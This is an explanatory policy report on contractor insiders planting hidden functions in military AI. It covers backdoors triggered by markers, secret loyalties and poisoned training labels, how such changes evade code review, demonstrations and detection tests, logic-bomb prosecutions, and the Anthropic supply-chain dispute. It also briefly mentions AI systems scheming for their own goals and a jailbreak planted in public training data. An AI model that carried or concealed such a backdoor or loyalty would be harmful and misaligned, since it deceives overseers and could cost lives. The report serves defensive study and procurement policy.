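# Hidden Functions in Military AI: Preventing and Detecting Unauthorised Changes by a Contractor's Employee

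## What a hidden function is and how defence AI gets built

Armed forces buy much of their artificial intelligence (AI) from private companies. In the United States, the buyer is the Department of Defense (DoD), which the current administration calls the Department of War. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites a count in which DoD's AI contracts rose from 254 to 657 in the year to August 2023. A government team called the programme office orders each system and is responsible for the result, but the people who write the code, gather the data and train the model mostly work for contractors. One of them could add a function that nobody approved and hide it from their own managers as well as the customer.

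An insider is a person with authorised access to a system, its code, its data or its premises. An archived US government page, *Insider Threat Mitigation*, reproduces similar wording from the National Insider Threat Task Force. The current page of that name, from the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), also counts anyone who once had access or who has knowledge of the organisation's resources. The wider definition is useful for software, because a programmer who has resigned may have left behind a function that first activates months later.

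A system's approved functions are what the contracting authority has agreed in writing that it may do. A hidden function is any other capability or behaviour that somebody deliberately added and concealed from those responsible for the system. Banerjee and Aarne use a looser idea, integrity, by which they mean freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications". An unauthorised change that everyone knew about would breach integrity but would not be a hidden function.

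Many hidden functions would be useless to their maker if they ran all the time, since somebody would notice. A backdoor is a hidden function that stays inactive until a particular input or condition, its trigger, appears. Banerjee and Aarne describe a military drone that works normally until it detects a particular visual marker, then fails to engage the target. Journalists often call such systems "sleeper agents", as in a Military.com article that natoaktual.cz summarised. A secret loyalty is a model's undisclosed tendency to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation across whatever tasks it gets, and it needs no trigger. Banerjee and Aarne rank this as the most severe long-term threat, because a capable enough model could adapt its behaviour to avoid detection. Plain sabotage, where a worker quietly makes a model worse at its job, is cruder, and ordinary performance tests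 have a fair chance of exposing it.

### Bugs, extras and disclosed limits

Suppose an image-ranking tool scores pictures taken at dusk too low. This is a bug if the training set happened to hold few dusk pictures, but a hidden function if someone removed them so that analysts would overlook the evening traffic on one road. The scores on the screen may be identical in both cases. The difference is intent and concealment, so the evidence has to come from records and people as well as from the tool. Odd behaviour alone proves little, because nobody need have planned it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that large language models can diverge from their trainers' goals or reflect mistakes in their training data. Company programmes against insider threats deal with both kinds of case. CISA's *Defining Insider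 Threats* covers malicious, complacent and unintentional acts, and the agency has since added material on AI to its guide, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026).

An extra feature that somebody openly asked for also differs from a hidden function, because nobody conceals it. For example, an analyst wants a button that copies the ten best pictures into a briefing, and an engineer adds it with their manager's knowledge. If nobody adds the button to the written list of approved functions, it remains unapproved and someone should correct that. The harm is indirect: after two years of such additions, the list no longer describes the system, and a hidden function is harder to spot among the harmless unlisted features.

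A restriction that the company has announced is not hidden either, however unwelcome it may be. In the best-known dispute, Anthropic refused to drop two contractual limits on DoD's use of its language model Claude, one on lethal autonomous warfare and one on mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 DoD designated the company a supply chain risk. In August the California court ruled for Anthropic, finding no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model. By then the government had retreated from its claim that Anthropic kept backdoor access to deployed systems.

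A month later the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a designation under another statute, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a system or introduce unwanted functionality (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). The majority read that statute as requiring no hostile intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

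So a supplier can lose its military business over a restriction it disclosed. That restriction still isn't a hidden function, since the two sides had spent months exchanging draft contract language about it. If an engineer with similar scruples secretly trained a tool to ignore certain targets, that would be a hidden function, regardless of the motive.

### A tool that ranks drone images

In an invented case, a drone brings back 20,000 images from a flight, and the analysts can look at perhaps 500 before the next flight lands. The programme office orders a tool that scores every image and puts the highest scores first. A hidden function in this tool could give images of one compound low scores, without deleting or falsifying any images. They would stay in the archive, around position 14,000, and no analyst would reach them.

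The programme office writes down the approved functions: the tool must rank the images, explain each ranking in a sentence, and send nothing outside the military network. The office also chooses the test that the tool must pass. Nobody in the office works on the code, but a contractor's employee on loan there could weaken a requirement or leak the test images to the people building the tool.

The prime contractor, the company that holds the contract, assigns a team of 40. They write the source code, which fetches images, passes them to a model and sorts the results. They also maintain the build settings, which control how a computer turns the source code into the program that people install. A worker who changes these settings can make the installed program differ from the code that colleagues have read. Because the model accepts text as well as images, the team gives it a system prompt,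 a set of standing instructions that come before any user input and describe what analysts look for. The team also sets tool permissions, which allow the model only to read the image store and write scores. Someone who widens those permissions enables the model to do more without changing the model itself.

A subcontractor labels 60,000 older images as important or unimportant, and the prime contractor uses them for post-training, the later and smaller round of training that fits a general model to its job. Banerjee and Aarne pay particular attention to this stage. Anyone can plant text on the public internet for a model's first, very large round of training, but they can't control whether it gets through the filters. Post-training data are mostly private, so tampering with them generally takes an insider, who can study the filters beforehand. Banerjee and Aarne also think it likely that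 companies vet these data less strictly. Their report is about the most advanced general-purpose models, but the reasoning seems to apply to the imagery tool too, because its data are just as private and fewer people look at them.

The model comes from a supplier, which trained it and delivers its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, describes one such arrangement in Maven, a US targeting system that the contractor Palantir runs and that used Anthropic's language model. An employee of the supplier could alter the training data or the weights before the prime contractor receives the model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) observes that even leading developers admit they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as staff working with a foreign intelligence service.

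In the arrangement that the California court examined, Anthropic has no access to its model once DoD has deployed it, cannot directly see how DoD uses it, and has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. A supplier may still be able to change a deployed model through updates. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the appeals court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates. For the imagery tool, the prime contractor sends an update every month, and an administrator at the analysts' base installs it. One update can replace any of the parts above, long after the tool passed its test.

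The analysts come last in the chain, but they can still change the tool's behaviour if it keeps learning from their ratings of its rankings. Those ratings are then training data too, and Banerjee and Aarne point out that people can shift a model's behaviour by systematically rewarding the wrong outputs.

### Written instructions and learned behaviour

A hidden function in ordinary software is written as instructions in the source code. In the imagery tool, it would be a line that takes 40 points off the score of any image from a given area. A worker may have disguised the line or put it in a file that nobody opens, but a reviewer who finds it can read it and ask who wrote it.

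A trained model has no such line. Write $x$ for an image and $w$ for the weights, of which there may be billions. The model computes a score $f_w(x)$ by multiplying and adding its way through all of them. During training a program compares that score with the label $y$ that a person gave the image, measures the error $L$, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla_w L\big(f_w(x),\,y\big)$$

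Here $\nabla_w L$ is how the error would change with each weight, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over the whole set of images, usually several times. The formula is the same whether a label is honest or false. If a labeller has marked one kind of vehicle as unimportant wherever it appears, training fits that pattern through the same small weight changes as any other, and the result is spread across the weights along with everything the model has properly learned. Someone who opened the file would see a long list of decimals. The amount of bad data need not be large. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of up to 13 billion parameters.

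The contrast is not sharp. Crude tampering with weights is detectable. Banerjee and Aarne explain that setting many weights to zero is easy to spot, and that adding random noise makes the model's error jump compared with earlier saved copies. They worry more about a swap, in which someone trains a compromised model elsewhere and replaces the real model's file with it. The system prompt is an intermediate case, because anyone can read it but what the model does with a given sentence depends on the weights.

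| Part | In the imagery tool | What a reviewer can read |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Fetches, sorts and displays images | Every instruction, given time |
| Build settings | Turn source code into the installed program | The settings; their effect shows only in the finished program |
| Training data | 60,000 labelled images | Each label, though a pattern across thousands is hard to see |
| Weights | Determine the score of each image | Numbers with no plain meaning |
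| System prompt | Describes what analysts look for | The text, but not how the model will act on it |
| Tool permissions | Limit what the model can reach | A short list |
| Updates | Replace any part above | As much as the replaced part allows |

### Why superiors may not notice

In a team of 40, perhaps two people understand the post-training well enough to spot something wrong with it. If one of them is the insider, only the other is left to notice. The manager who signs the release relies on what specialists report, and has usually worked with them for years. That trust is mostly deserved, but it means that an unusual change from a respected colleague gets less scrutiny than the same change from a newcomer.

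The volume of changes also makes review difficult. If the team makes 150 changes a week and its lead spends two minutes on each, review takes five hours, and two minutes is too short to find anything the author of a change meant to hide. Coding assistants increase the volume. Banerjee and Aarne cite statements by large technology companies that AI was generating 25 to 30% of new code, and those statements were already dated when their report appeared.

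People higher up the chain judge the tool by watching it work. *Jay Meil*, an ExecutiveBiz interview with the chief data scientist of the defence contractor SAIC, describes programme officers who increasingly use faster, non-traditional contract routes and want to move to a working product based on evidence of success. Meil sells to these officers, so he has an interest in this account, but the incentive he describes is plausible. A successful demonstration is the wrong kind of evidence for ruling out a hidden function, because a backdoored ranking tool will perform well when the demonstration doesn't include the trigger.

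### The junior engineer, the administrator and the executive

How much a worker can do, and who might notice, depends heavily on the job. A junior engineer on the imagery tool handles the labels, the training runs and the code directly. Banerjee and Aarne stress that such people have hands-on access, while their actions are less visible than an executive's. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme on hidden behaviour in models, also concludes that junior insiders could do substantial harm, though it relies on a thinly documented press report about an intern who allegedly sabotaged a training run. The junior engineer usually can't waive a check, so if a second person must review the change, the engineer has to deceive that person.

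An administrator may know little about machine learning but runs the accounts, the build server, the logs and the installation of updates, and so can swap a file, widen a permission and perhaps erase the record of doing so. A disputed recent allegation illustrates what such access could allow. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* reports that, according to an October 2026 WIRED investigation, a contractor's worker connected a personal AI coding agent to a DoD production environment for about two months. The worker's credentials reportedly gave the agent administrative access, which let it write and deploy software and create cloud servers. Accenture says that an independent investigation found the allegations to be without merit. The allegations concern the use of an unapproved tool, and nobody has shown that anyone planted a hidden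 function.

The executive seldom edits a file. Banerjee and Aarne, writing about the heads of frontier AI companies, note that senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review. At the imagery contractor, a division head might tell the team to take a set of weights from an outside partner and skip the review because delivery is on Friday. The engineers who install the file may have no idea what is in it. The company's own approvals then offer little protection, because the insider is at the top of the approval chain and has only the programme office left to deceive.

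## Recorded cases and how likely the risk is

The best-documented cases in which a worker at a defence contractor hid something in a system involve ordinary software, not trained models. They are still relevant because the workers held positions that also exist in the team of 40 behind the imagery tool, and because the ways colleagues found the changes help show what would go unfound.

### A payroll system during a change of contractor

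The US Army Reserve ran its pay, transfers and promotions through a program called the Regional Level Application Software. In 2012 the company in charge of the program gave a subcontractor, Mittesh Das, lead responsibility for it because of his long experience with it. Another company later won the contract when it was rebid, and took over on 24 November 2014. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Georgia Man Sentenced for Compromising U.S. Army Computer Program*, Das inserted a logic bomb in the days before the handover. A logic bomb is a simple backdoor designed to cause damage at a set time or when a set condition is met, and it does nothing until then.

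Army Times (2016), citing the indictment, dates the act to about 21 to 23 November. The code activated on the 25th, so it lay dormant for two to four days. Faults appeared by the end of the month in a system that served nearly 200,000 reservists, and staff found the suspicious code during routine troubleshooting. ITPro's *IT contractor guilty of interfering with US Army database* reports that reservists' pay was delayed by an average of 17 days.

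The Army spent about $2.6 million on labour to remove the code, restore the data and check the whole system for anything else Das might have left. A jury found him guilty in September 2017 after a three-day trial, as the U.S. Attorney's Office reported in *Federal Jury Convicts Georgia Man for Compromising U.S. Army Computer Program* (2017). The judge later sentenced him to two years in prison and ordered him to repay $1.5 million.

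Das acted in the few days when he had already lost the work but still had a lead developer's access. The imagery contractor will go through similar periods, for instance when it replaces the subcontractor that labels the images.

### A rocket database and a lucky find

*Defense Firm Uncovers Computer 'Logic Bomb'* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) describes the federal indictment of Michael Lauffenburger, the main designer of a record-keeping program for the Atlas rocket at General Dynamics in San Diego. Officials said this role gave him unlimited access to the files he set out to destroy. In March 1991 he wrote a program called "Cleanup" and resigned four days later. The program was set to start at 6 p.m. on 24 May, the Friday before a holiday weekend, destroy the database of rocket parts, delete some programs the company used to answer government requests, and then delete itself. Investigators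 believed he hoped to return as a well-paid consultant and repair the damage.

Another programmer found the program by accident and disarmed it. The Los Angeles Times dates this to April, while an Associated Press report in Stars and Stripes, *Man sentenced for setting up computer virus* (1992), gives early May, so the program was in place for up to two months. Lauffenburger pleaded guilty to attempted computer tampering. He received a $5,000 fine, three years' probation and 200 hours of community service, and prosecutors dropped the charges that could have sent him to prison.

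Without that accident, General Dynamics would have lost its data over a long weekend, found no program to blame, and perhaps hired the culprit to help. My TechDecisions relays a similar case, in which a freelancer named Tinley pleaded guilty to damaging a client's computers. Prosecutors said that he had set faults in the client's spreadsheets to appear every few years. The client called him in each time, and he "fixed" the fault by postponing its date. This could go on for years because the client relied on him to explain the faults he had created.

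Grievance and money recur as motives. *Man found guilty of planting infinite loop logic bomb on ex-employer's system* (Cluley, 2025) describes Davis Lu, who had been a developer at the engineering firm Eaton since 2007. Lu planted the logic bomb after a restructuring reduced his responsibilities and he feared for his job.

### The ByteDance intern

The closest recorded case to a contractor's employee tampering with military AI happened in 2024 at ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok. It did not involve the military, and the people involved still disagree about most of what happened.

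Tian Keyu was an intern in a ByteDance research group that trained image and video models. ByteDance ended his internship in August 2024 and sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), alleging that he had deliberately attacked its model training (The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024)). The court of first instance treated the matter as a breach of contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan and forfeit his wages, according to Yang's article on the Chinese site DoNews, *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* (2026). ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

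Tian admits that he interfered with another intern's training jobs. According to Yang's summary of an October 2026 podcast interview, he says that he had a chatbot write a program that stopped or froze the jobs, and that he ran it by hand about five times in ten days. He objects to the word "poisoning". United Daily News' *因「嚴重違規」遭解僱…字節跳動前實習生設實驗室 獲注資3000萬美元* reports that he has also said he wanted to free computing capacity for other researchers.

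Former colleagues responded with a long technical report on the day the interview appeared. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) summarises their account, in which the trouble began in mid-March 2024, when experiments kept failing on a small project that drew some of its data from a server shared by the whole group. They say it continued until 30 July, when they caught Tian in the act, and that his personal folder held scripts for spoiling training runs while making the faults look like unreliable hardware. Huxiu points out that the first project hit used fewer than a hundred processors, and that spoiled runs waste computing capacity without freeing it for anyone, which fits badly with the motive Tian gives. Huxiu also warns that this is one side's story, to which Tian had not yet replied.

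Another allegation in the same dispute resembles a hidden function more closely. Tian had put what he presented as his own image model on an internal channel for the team to test. iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) reports that the colleagues now say it was actually PixArt, a publicly available model. iFeng checked the public profiles of three people who had signed the document and found that two were joint first authors on one of the affected projects. The document therefore probably comes from people who were there, but that doesn't settle who is right. If the colleagues are right, a group of specialists tested the model for some time without noticing that it wasn't the one Tian claimed.

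By every account, the damage was limited. ByteDance called reports of 8,000 affected processors and losses of more than ten million dollars greatly exaggerated, and said that only the group's internal research had suffered. It is far less certain how long the interference lasted. Tian says ten days, but his colleagues say more than four months, and outsiders cannot yet tell who is right. The longer it lasted, the worse it reflects on the group's checks, since a shorter interference would have been easier to miss.

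A Chinese criminal case from the same year had a more severe outcome, though the act was cruder. An engineer in Beijing used an old account that his employer had never closed to delete another department's files. Maintenance staff noticed after 17 hours, by which time 89 terabytes of training material and models had been deleted. He was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison (Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026)). The staff discovered the deletion within hours rather than months because he did nothing that could hide the loss of so many files.

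### Why the cases give no rate

Neither the court and press accounts above nor Banerjee and Aarne describe an insider putting a backdoor in the weights of a fielded military model. The Accenture allegation, even if true, would not be such a case. The attack that Banerjee and Aarne cite to show that tampering already happens came from an outsider, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator. He placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was later trained on, which let users get round its safety limits.

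It is tempting to conclude that the risk is tiny. Whether that follows depends on how many planted functions ever come to light. Let $N$ be the number of workers with enough access in a given period, $r$ the share of them who plant something, $d$ the chance that somebody finds it, and $p$ the chance that the find becomes public. The number of public cases $k$ is then roughly

$$k \approx N \, r \, d \, p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r \approx \frac{k}{N\,d\,p}.$$

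Suppose there are three public cases of planted functions among 100,000 workers. If every planted function came to light, three of those workers planted one. If only one in a hundred came to light, 300 did. The number of public cases is the same either way, so counting them more carefully doesn't help determine how many workers planted one.

The chance of discovery also differs greatly between kinds of change. Das's code broke a payroll, and the Army would have looked for the cause whoever was at fault. A function that gives low scores to pictures of one compound would cause no obvious fault for anyone to investigate. Public cases therefore heavily over-represent changes that caused damage and people who were careless or unlucky.

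Recorded cases also leave out incidents that companies never disclose. Fortune (2024) reported that ByteDance dismissed Tian in August 2024 but confirmed the dismissal only in October, after posts about the affair had spread on Chinese social media. A defence contractor has at least as much reason to keep quiet, since its customer may classify the incident and its competitors could benefit from the news.

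Inspecting models directly would be better than waiting for news. Even then a clean result means little unless the inspection is good. If inspectors examine $n$ fielded models and find no backdoor, the share $b$ of models that contain one could still, at the usual 95% confidence level, be as high as the value that solves

$$(1 - b\,d)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad b \approx \frac{3}{n\,d}.$$

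When 60 models all test clean, $b$ is at most about 5% if the test detects every backdoor, but it could be 50% if the test detects only one in ten.

A positive result would also need careful interpretation. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI programme, found that models often develop weaknesses that work like backdoors although nobody put them there. For example, a model may learn to associate cows with grass because they appeared together in its training pictures. Such a weakness in the imagery tool would not count as an insider case.

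### How likely insiders are, compared with others

No one knows the rate of such attacks, so people who write about the risk reason from motive, access and ability. Banerjee and Aarne consider four kinds of attacker on the most advanced AI models. They judge nation-states the most likely, because these have strong motives, large budgets and a record of sabotaging industrial and nuclear equipment. They call insiders "moderately likely" because an employee already has access and knows where monitoring is weak, but risks prison. They rate terrorist organisations moderately likely to try, but less likely to succeed. The fourth kind is AI systems that pursue their own goals, though Banerjee and Aarne think current models probably lack the ability to carry out such an attack. They leave out criminals who want money, because theft and ransomware pay better.

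The ranking has no numbers, and its categories overlap, as Banerjee and Aarne say. An intelligence service that recruits an engineer at the imagery contractor is a nation-state attacker with an insider's access. Ranking nation-states first is therefore no reason for a programme office to focus on the network and worry less about staff. If only employees can touch the data, recruiting one of them may be the easiest way to reach it.

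This assessment relies heavily on fear of prosecution as a deterrent. Das's prison sentence supports that. But Banerjee and Aarne say in a footnote that, to their knowledge, no court has tested the main US computer-crime law against an employee who subverts a model through access the employer had granted. Lauffenburger's fine and Tian's civil judgment were also mild. Deterrence also depends on whether a worker expects to be caught, and someone who can pass off a few hundred wrong labels as honest mistakes might not.

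Banerjee and Aarne write that current models lack the awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for someone, so a sophisticated secret loyalty isn't yet possible. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports that researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into models with public weights, and that auditors can't detect them if they can only question the model and read its answers. This is consistent with Banerjee and Aarne's view that the same tampering with training data may produce a crude bias in a weak model and real scheming in a strong one. They expect models to gain the missing abilities in the near future.

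The risk to the imagery tool hardly depends on that question, because a basic backdoor is enough to push one compound down the list, and Banerjee and Aarne describe such backdoors as already feasible.

### The case for the defenders

Banerjee has since made a more hopeful argument in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (Banerjee, 2026), published in May. He thinks secret loyalties will be a serious risk within a few years but are easier to defend against than AI systems that develop bad goals by themselves. He also doubts that a lone researcher could instil a sophisticated loyalty without a lot of help from AI. An attacker would therefore probably wait until AI systems can do AI research, and then have one do the work.

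He gives five reasons for optimism. Defenders who know the attacker's method can run it themselves and learn what traces it leaves, although he calls this only a possibility. The attacker has to instruct the AI system that does the research, so defenders can watch the messages that people send to such systems. One person is unlikely to have corrupted the models of several companies, so defenders can use those models to check each other. Defenders who catch an attacker can remove that person and retrain with more confidence. The list of people a model might secretly serve is short enough for defenders to test each name. It has perhaps 25 people if limited to those who matter most, or 500 to 2,000 if it includes all the relevant technical insiders.

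All five are comparisons with misaligned AI, and a contractor's employee is a different kind of opponent. Watching messages to an AI researcher won't catch someone who changes image labels by hand. A list of names won't help testers find a hidden function that protects a place, because they would have to guess which compound in the archive the insider wants to protect.

Cross-checking is a more robust safeguard. The programme office could have a second company build a ranking model and look at the images on which the two models disagree. This works only if the second model learned from different labels. If both companies trained on the same 60,000 images from the same subcontractor, both models would rank the compound near the bottom and the comparison would miss it. Banerjee's reservation is that one AI company will more likely than not get so far ahead that no comparable model exists to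 check its own.

Removing the culprit and retraining the model is also realistic for a small tool, and costs less than it would for a frontier model. The Army's experience with Das suggests that most of the work is finding out what else the person touched.

In *Secretly Loyal AIs*, Banerjee estimated that the training for a simple backdoor from published research would cost around $30. He thinks the hard part is getting the altered model into use, because an AI company has many versions of a model and several teams have a say in which one it adopts. An insider has far less to overcome at a contractor with a team of 40, one model and a monthly delivery date, because whoever prepares the training data there is already working on the version that analysts will receive.

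### A warning from the Senate

On 7 October 2026 Senator Jim Banks of Indiana wrote to the defence secretary and the White House budget director that insiders at leading AI companies were becoming "a direct risk to military operations". He meant employees who might reveal how the military uses a model, steal its weights or insert backdoors. According to IANS, an Indian news agency, he asked the Pentagon to find out from developers how they guard against espionage, which assets they consider most sensitive and how they control employees' access. He also asked for a briefing on which Pentagon offices are responsible and what extra money or staff they need.

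Banks identified no new incident. He cited the January conviction of a former Google engineer for taking confidential information about AI technology to benefit businesses in China. The case is relevant to access, because a person who can copy secret files can often alter them too, but it is little evidence of how many people would want to plant a hidden function. Banks mainly argues that as the armed forces depend more on models from a handful of companies, one disloyal employee can do more harm, even if disloyal employees are no more common than before.

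That is a claim about the size of the loss, and a programme office can use it without first settling the likelihood. Let $C$ be the yearly cost of a control, $L$ the loss if a hidden function succeeds, and $e$ the share of attempts that the control would stop. The control pays for itself if the yearly chance of a successful attempt without it is higher than

$$q^{*} = \frac{C}{e\,L}.$$

A second reviewer for the imagery tool's training data might cost $150,000 a year and stop half of all attempts. If a successful attempt would cost $2.6 million, as in the payroll case, the reviewer is worth paying for only if the yearly chance of one without the reviewer is above about 11.5%, and few people would put it that high. If a successful attempt would make analysts miss a missile launcher, and the office sets that loss at $50 million, the threshold falls to 0.6%. Someone who agrees with Banerjee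 about the defenders' advantages could still find a chance of that size plausible for a small contractor. The assumption that the reviewer would stop half of attempts is the most doubtful, because an insider who knows how the reviewer works will choose changes that the reviewer tends to pass.

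## What the law and the contract must require

Few contractors will pay $150,000 a year for a second reviewer of training data unless they have to. The requirement can come from a law or regulation that covers defence contractors in general, or from the contract for one system. As of late 2026, US law covers stolen data and hostile suppliers in some detail but has much less on a trusted employee who quietly changes a model, so a programme office has to put most of what it needs into the contract.

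### Duties already in force

A standard clause in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), DoD's rulebook for its contracts, gives a contractor 72 hours after discovering a cyber incident to report it (252.204-7012). This works well for a break-in that sets off alarms, but badly for something a colleague has hidden. At General Dynamics, the "Cleanup" program had been in place for weeks before another programmer found it by chance, and a 72-hour period would have started only then. If nobody notices that 300 image labels are wrong, the period never starts.

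The second general duty is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), an assessment scheme for defence contractors that handle certain categories of regulated data. DoD finalised it in autumn 2025, and Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI* (2026) expects it to cover the whole defence industry. The scheme mainly aims to keep regulated data safe, so a contractor might still qualify for certification if an engineer relabelled those 300 images without leaking any of them.

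Companies that do classified work also go through vetting. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a DoD security agency took 18 months to vet Anthropic before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. Such a clearance is a judgement about the company, and a programme office can't use it to determine whether an engineer there has altered a file.

### The framework that Congress ordered

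Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 addresses the problem more directly. It requires DoD to write a security framework for the AI it acquires and then add that framework to the DFARS and to CMMC. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists the act as Public Law 119-60, so it is in force, but section 1513 puts no duty on contractors yet.

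According to Crowell & Moring, the risks the framework has to address include data poisoning, where someone contaminates a training set so that the model misclassifies things or carries a hidden weakness, and deliberate tampering with hardware, software, data or processes. The framework will cover source code, weights, and the data, methods and software used to develop the system. For the imagery tool, that includes nearly everything an insider could tamper with. The duties will apply to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such AI under a DoD contract.

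The act also focuses the framework on the highly capable systems that attackers are most likely to want, and these get the strictest requirements. A tool that ranks pictures may have lighter requirements, although a backdoor in it could lead to deaths. DoD must also weigh the benefit of each new requirement against how much it would slow AI down.

Congress set no date for the framework to take effect, but it asked for a plan with milestones and a status report by 16 June 2026. CMMC began with a provision in the act for fiscal year 2020 and took more than five years to become final. Crowell & Moring notes that many contractors were still unprepared for it. If this framework takes as long, a four-year contract for the imagery tool could end before the new rules take effect. The programme office can allow for that by adding a sentence to the contract that commits the contractor to adopt the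 framework once DoD publishes it, and by including its own clauses to apply until then.

### Bills on insiders at AI companies

Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill on this subject, S. 5601, on 29 September 2026, eight days before Banks sent the letter described earlier. In the letter, Banks accepted that leading AI companies already run security programmes but argued that private industry cannot deal with the threat alone, according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*.

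*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would give the defence secretary 180 days to issue reporting rules for large AI contractors. The companies would have to disclose information including who has access to the weights and to training, any sabotage of data or models, and cases where a model evaded safeguards or took unprompted actions. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that this information was still accurate and complete. They would also have to report serious incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovery, and material vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days.

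The certificate would confirm that the company's reports are up to date, not that each model is clean. The imagery tool gets an update every month, so analysts would receive about three updates between certificates. The bill also depends on the company's honesty. If the executive who signs the certificate is the insider, signing a false one has no added consequences for that person until somebody finds the hidden function.

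The bill would not cover the imagery contractor. The Vanguard USA sets out two tests a company must meet to be covered. It must hold or seek DoD contracts for AI worth at least $100 million in total. It must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years, including spending by affiliated companies, or use a model from a company that did. A team of 40 with a $20 million contract could fail the first test even if it passed the second through its model supplier.

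Another Senate bill, S. 4656, defines who is covered without a dollar threshold. Its published text treats any agreement to develop, train, fine-tune, evaluate, host or integrate an AI model for DoD as a covered contract. A covered contractor is one that "develops or provides" a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced, under such a contract. The imagery contractor does not develop the model, but it arguably provides one inside its tool. The drafters could easily settle that point in the final wording, and their decision would affect a great many small firms.

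A gentler proposal, a June amendment posted by the House Rules Committee (2026), would have the defence secretary issue voluntary guidance on insider threats for AI contractors within 180 days and assess the risks within a year. The guidance could help firms that want to improve, but a contractor that wants to save money could ignore it.

Congress often enacts proposals like these as part of the annual defence authorisation act. On 17 November 2026, The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that Congress had yet to negotiate and pass the act for fiscal year 2027, with little time left before Democrats take over both chambers.

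| Rule | Status in November 2026 | Effect on the imagery contractor |
|---|---|---|
| DFARS 252.204-7012 | In force | Must report, but only after somebody discovers an incident |
| CMMC | In force | Must protect any regulated data it handles |
| Section 1513 framework | Ordered, with no deadline | Duties later, perhaps light ones |
| S. 5601 | In a Senate committee | None, because its contracts are too small |
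| S. 4656 | Proposed | Unclear, since it passes on another company's model |
| House amendment on guidance | Proposed | No binding duty |

### Section 3252 and the Anthropic dispute

Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code already allows the defence secretary to bar a company from supplying sensitive national security systems in order to reduce supply chain risk. It defines that risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage such a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise undermine it. This definition comes close to describing a hidden function.

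Before using this power, the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain to Congress which other measures he considered. Anthropic became the first American company to be designated a supply chain risk when Pete Hegseth used the power against it in March 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

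Emil Michael, DoD's undersecretary for research and engineering, set out the government's technical case in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable its model Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also feared that the model would get worse as Anthropic fed it new data, and that DoD would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

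Anthropic answered that it hands the model to DoD or to a prime contractor and has no access to it after that. The delivered model is static, so it cannot change by itself. Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it. Before each replacement goes into use, DoD and outside cloud companies test it by giving it realistic tasks and comparing its answers with earlier results and with human answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests. The government offered nothing to rebut this account.

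Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She read section 3252 as aimed at covert acts, and found that an open disagreement over contract terms was not one. She observed that many defence software suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update, so this possibility did not set Anthropic apart. She also found no sign that Hegseth had actually considered less intrusive measures. The evidence against a real fear of sabotage included an email that Michael sent to Anthropic on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

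The ruling does not establish that Claude contains no hidden function. Most of Anthropic's evidence concerned what the company can do after delivery, whereas an employee would plant a backdoor during training. A static model cannot drift, but it keeps any backdoor it had when it was delivered. The testing is more relevant, and Lin noted that the government had not countered Anthropic's evidence that these tests would find planted vulnerabilities. However, the government's failure to rebut that evidence does not prove it correct. Realistic tasks will reveal a backdoor only if one of them happens to contain the trigger.

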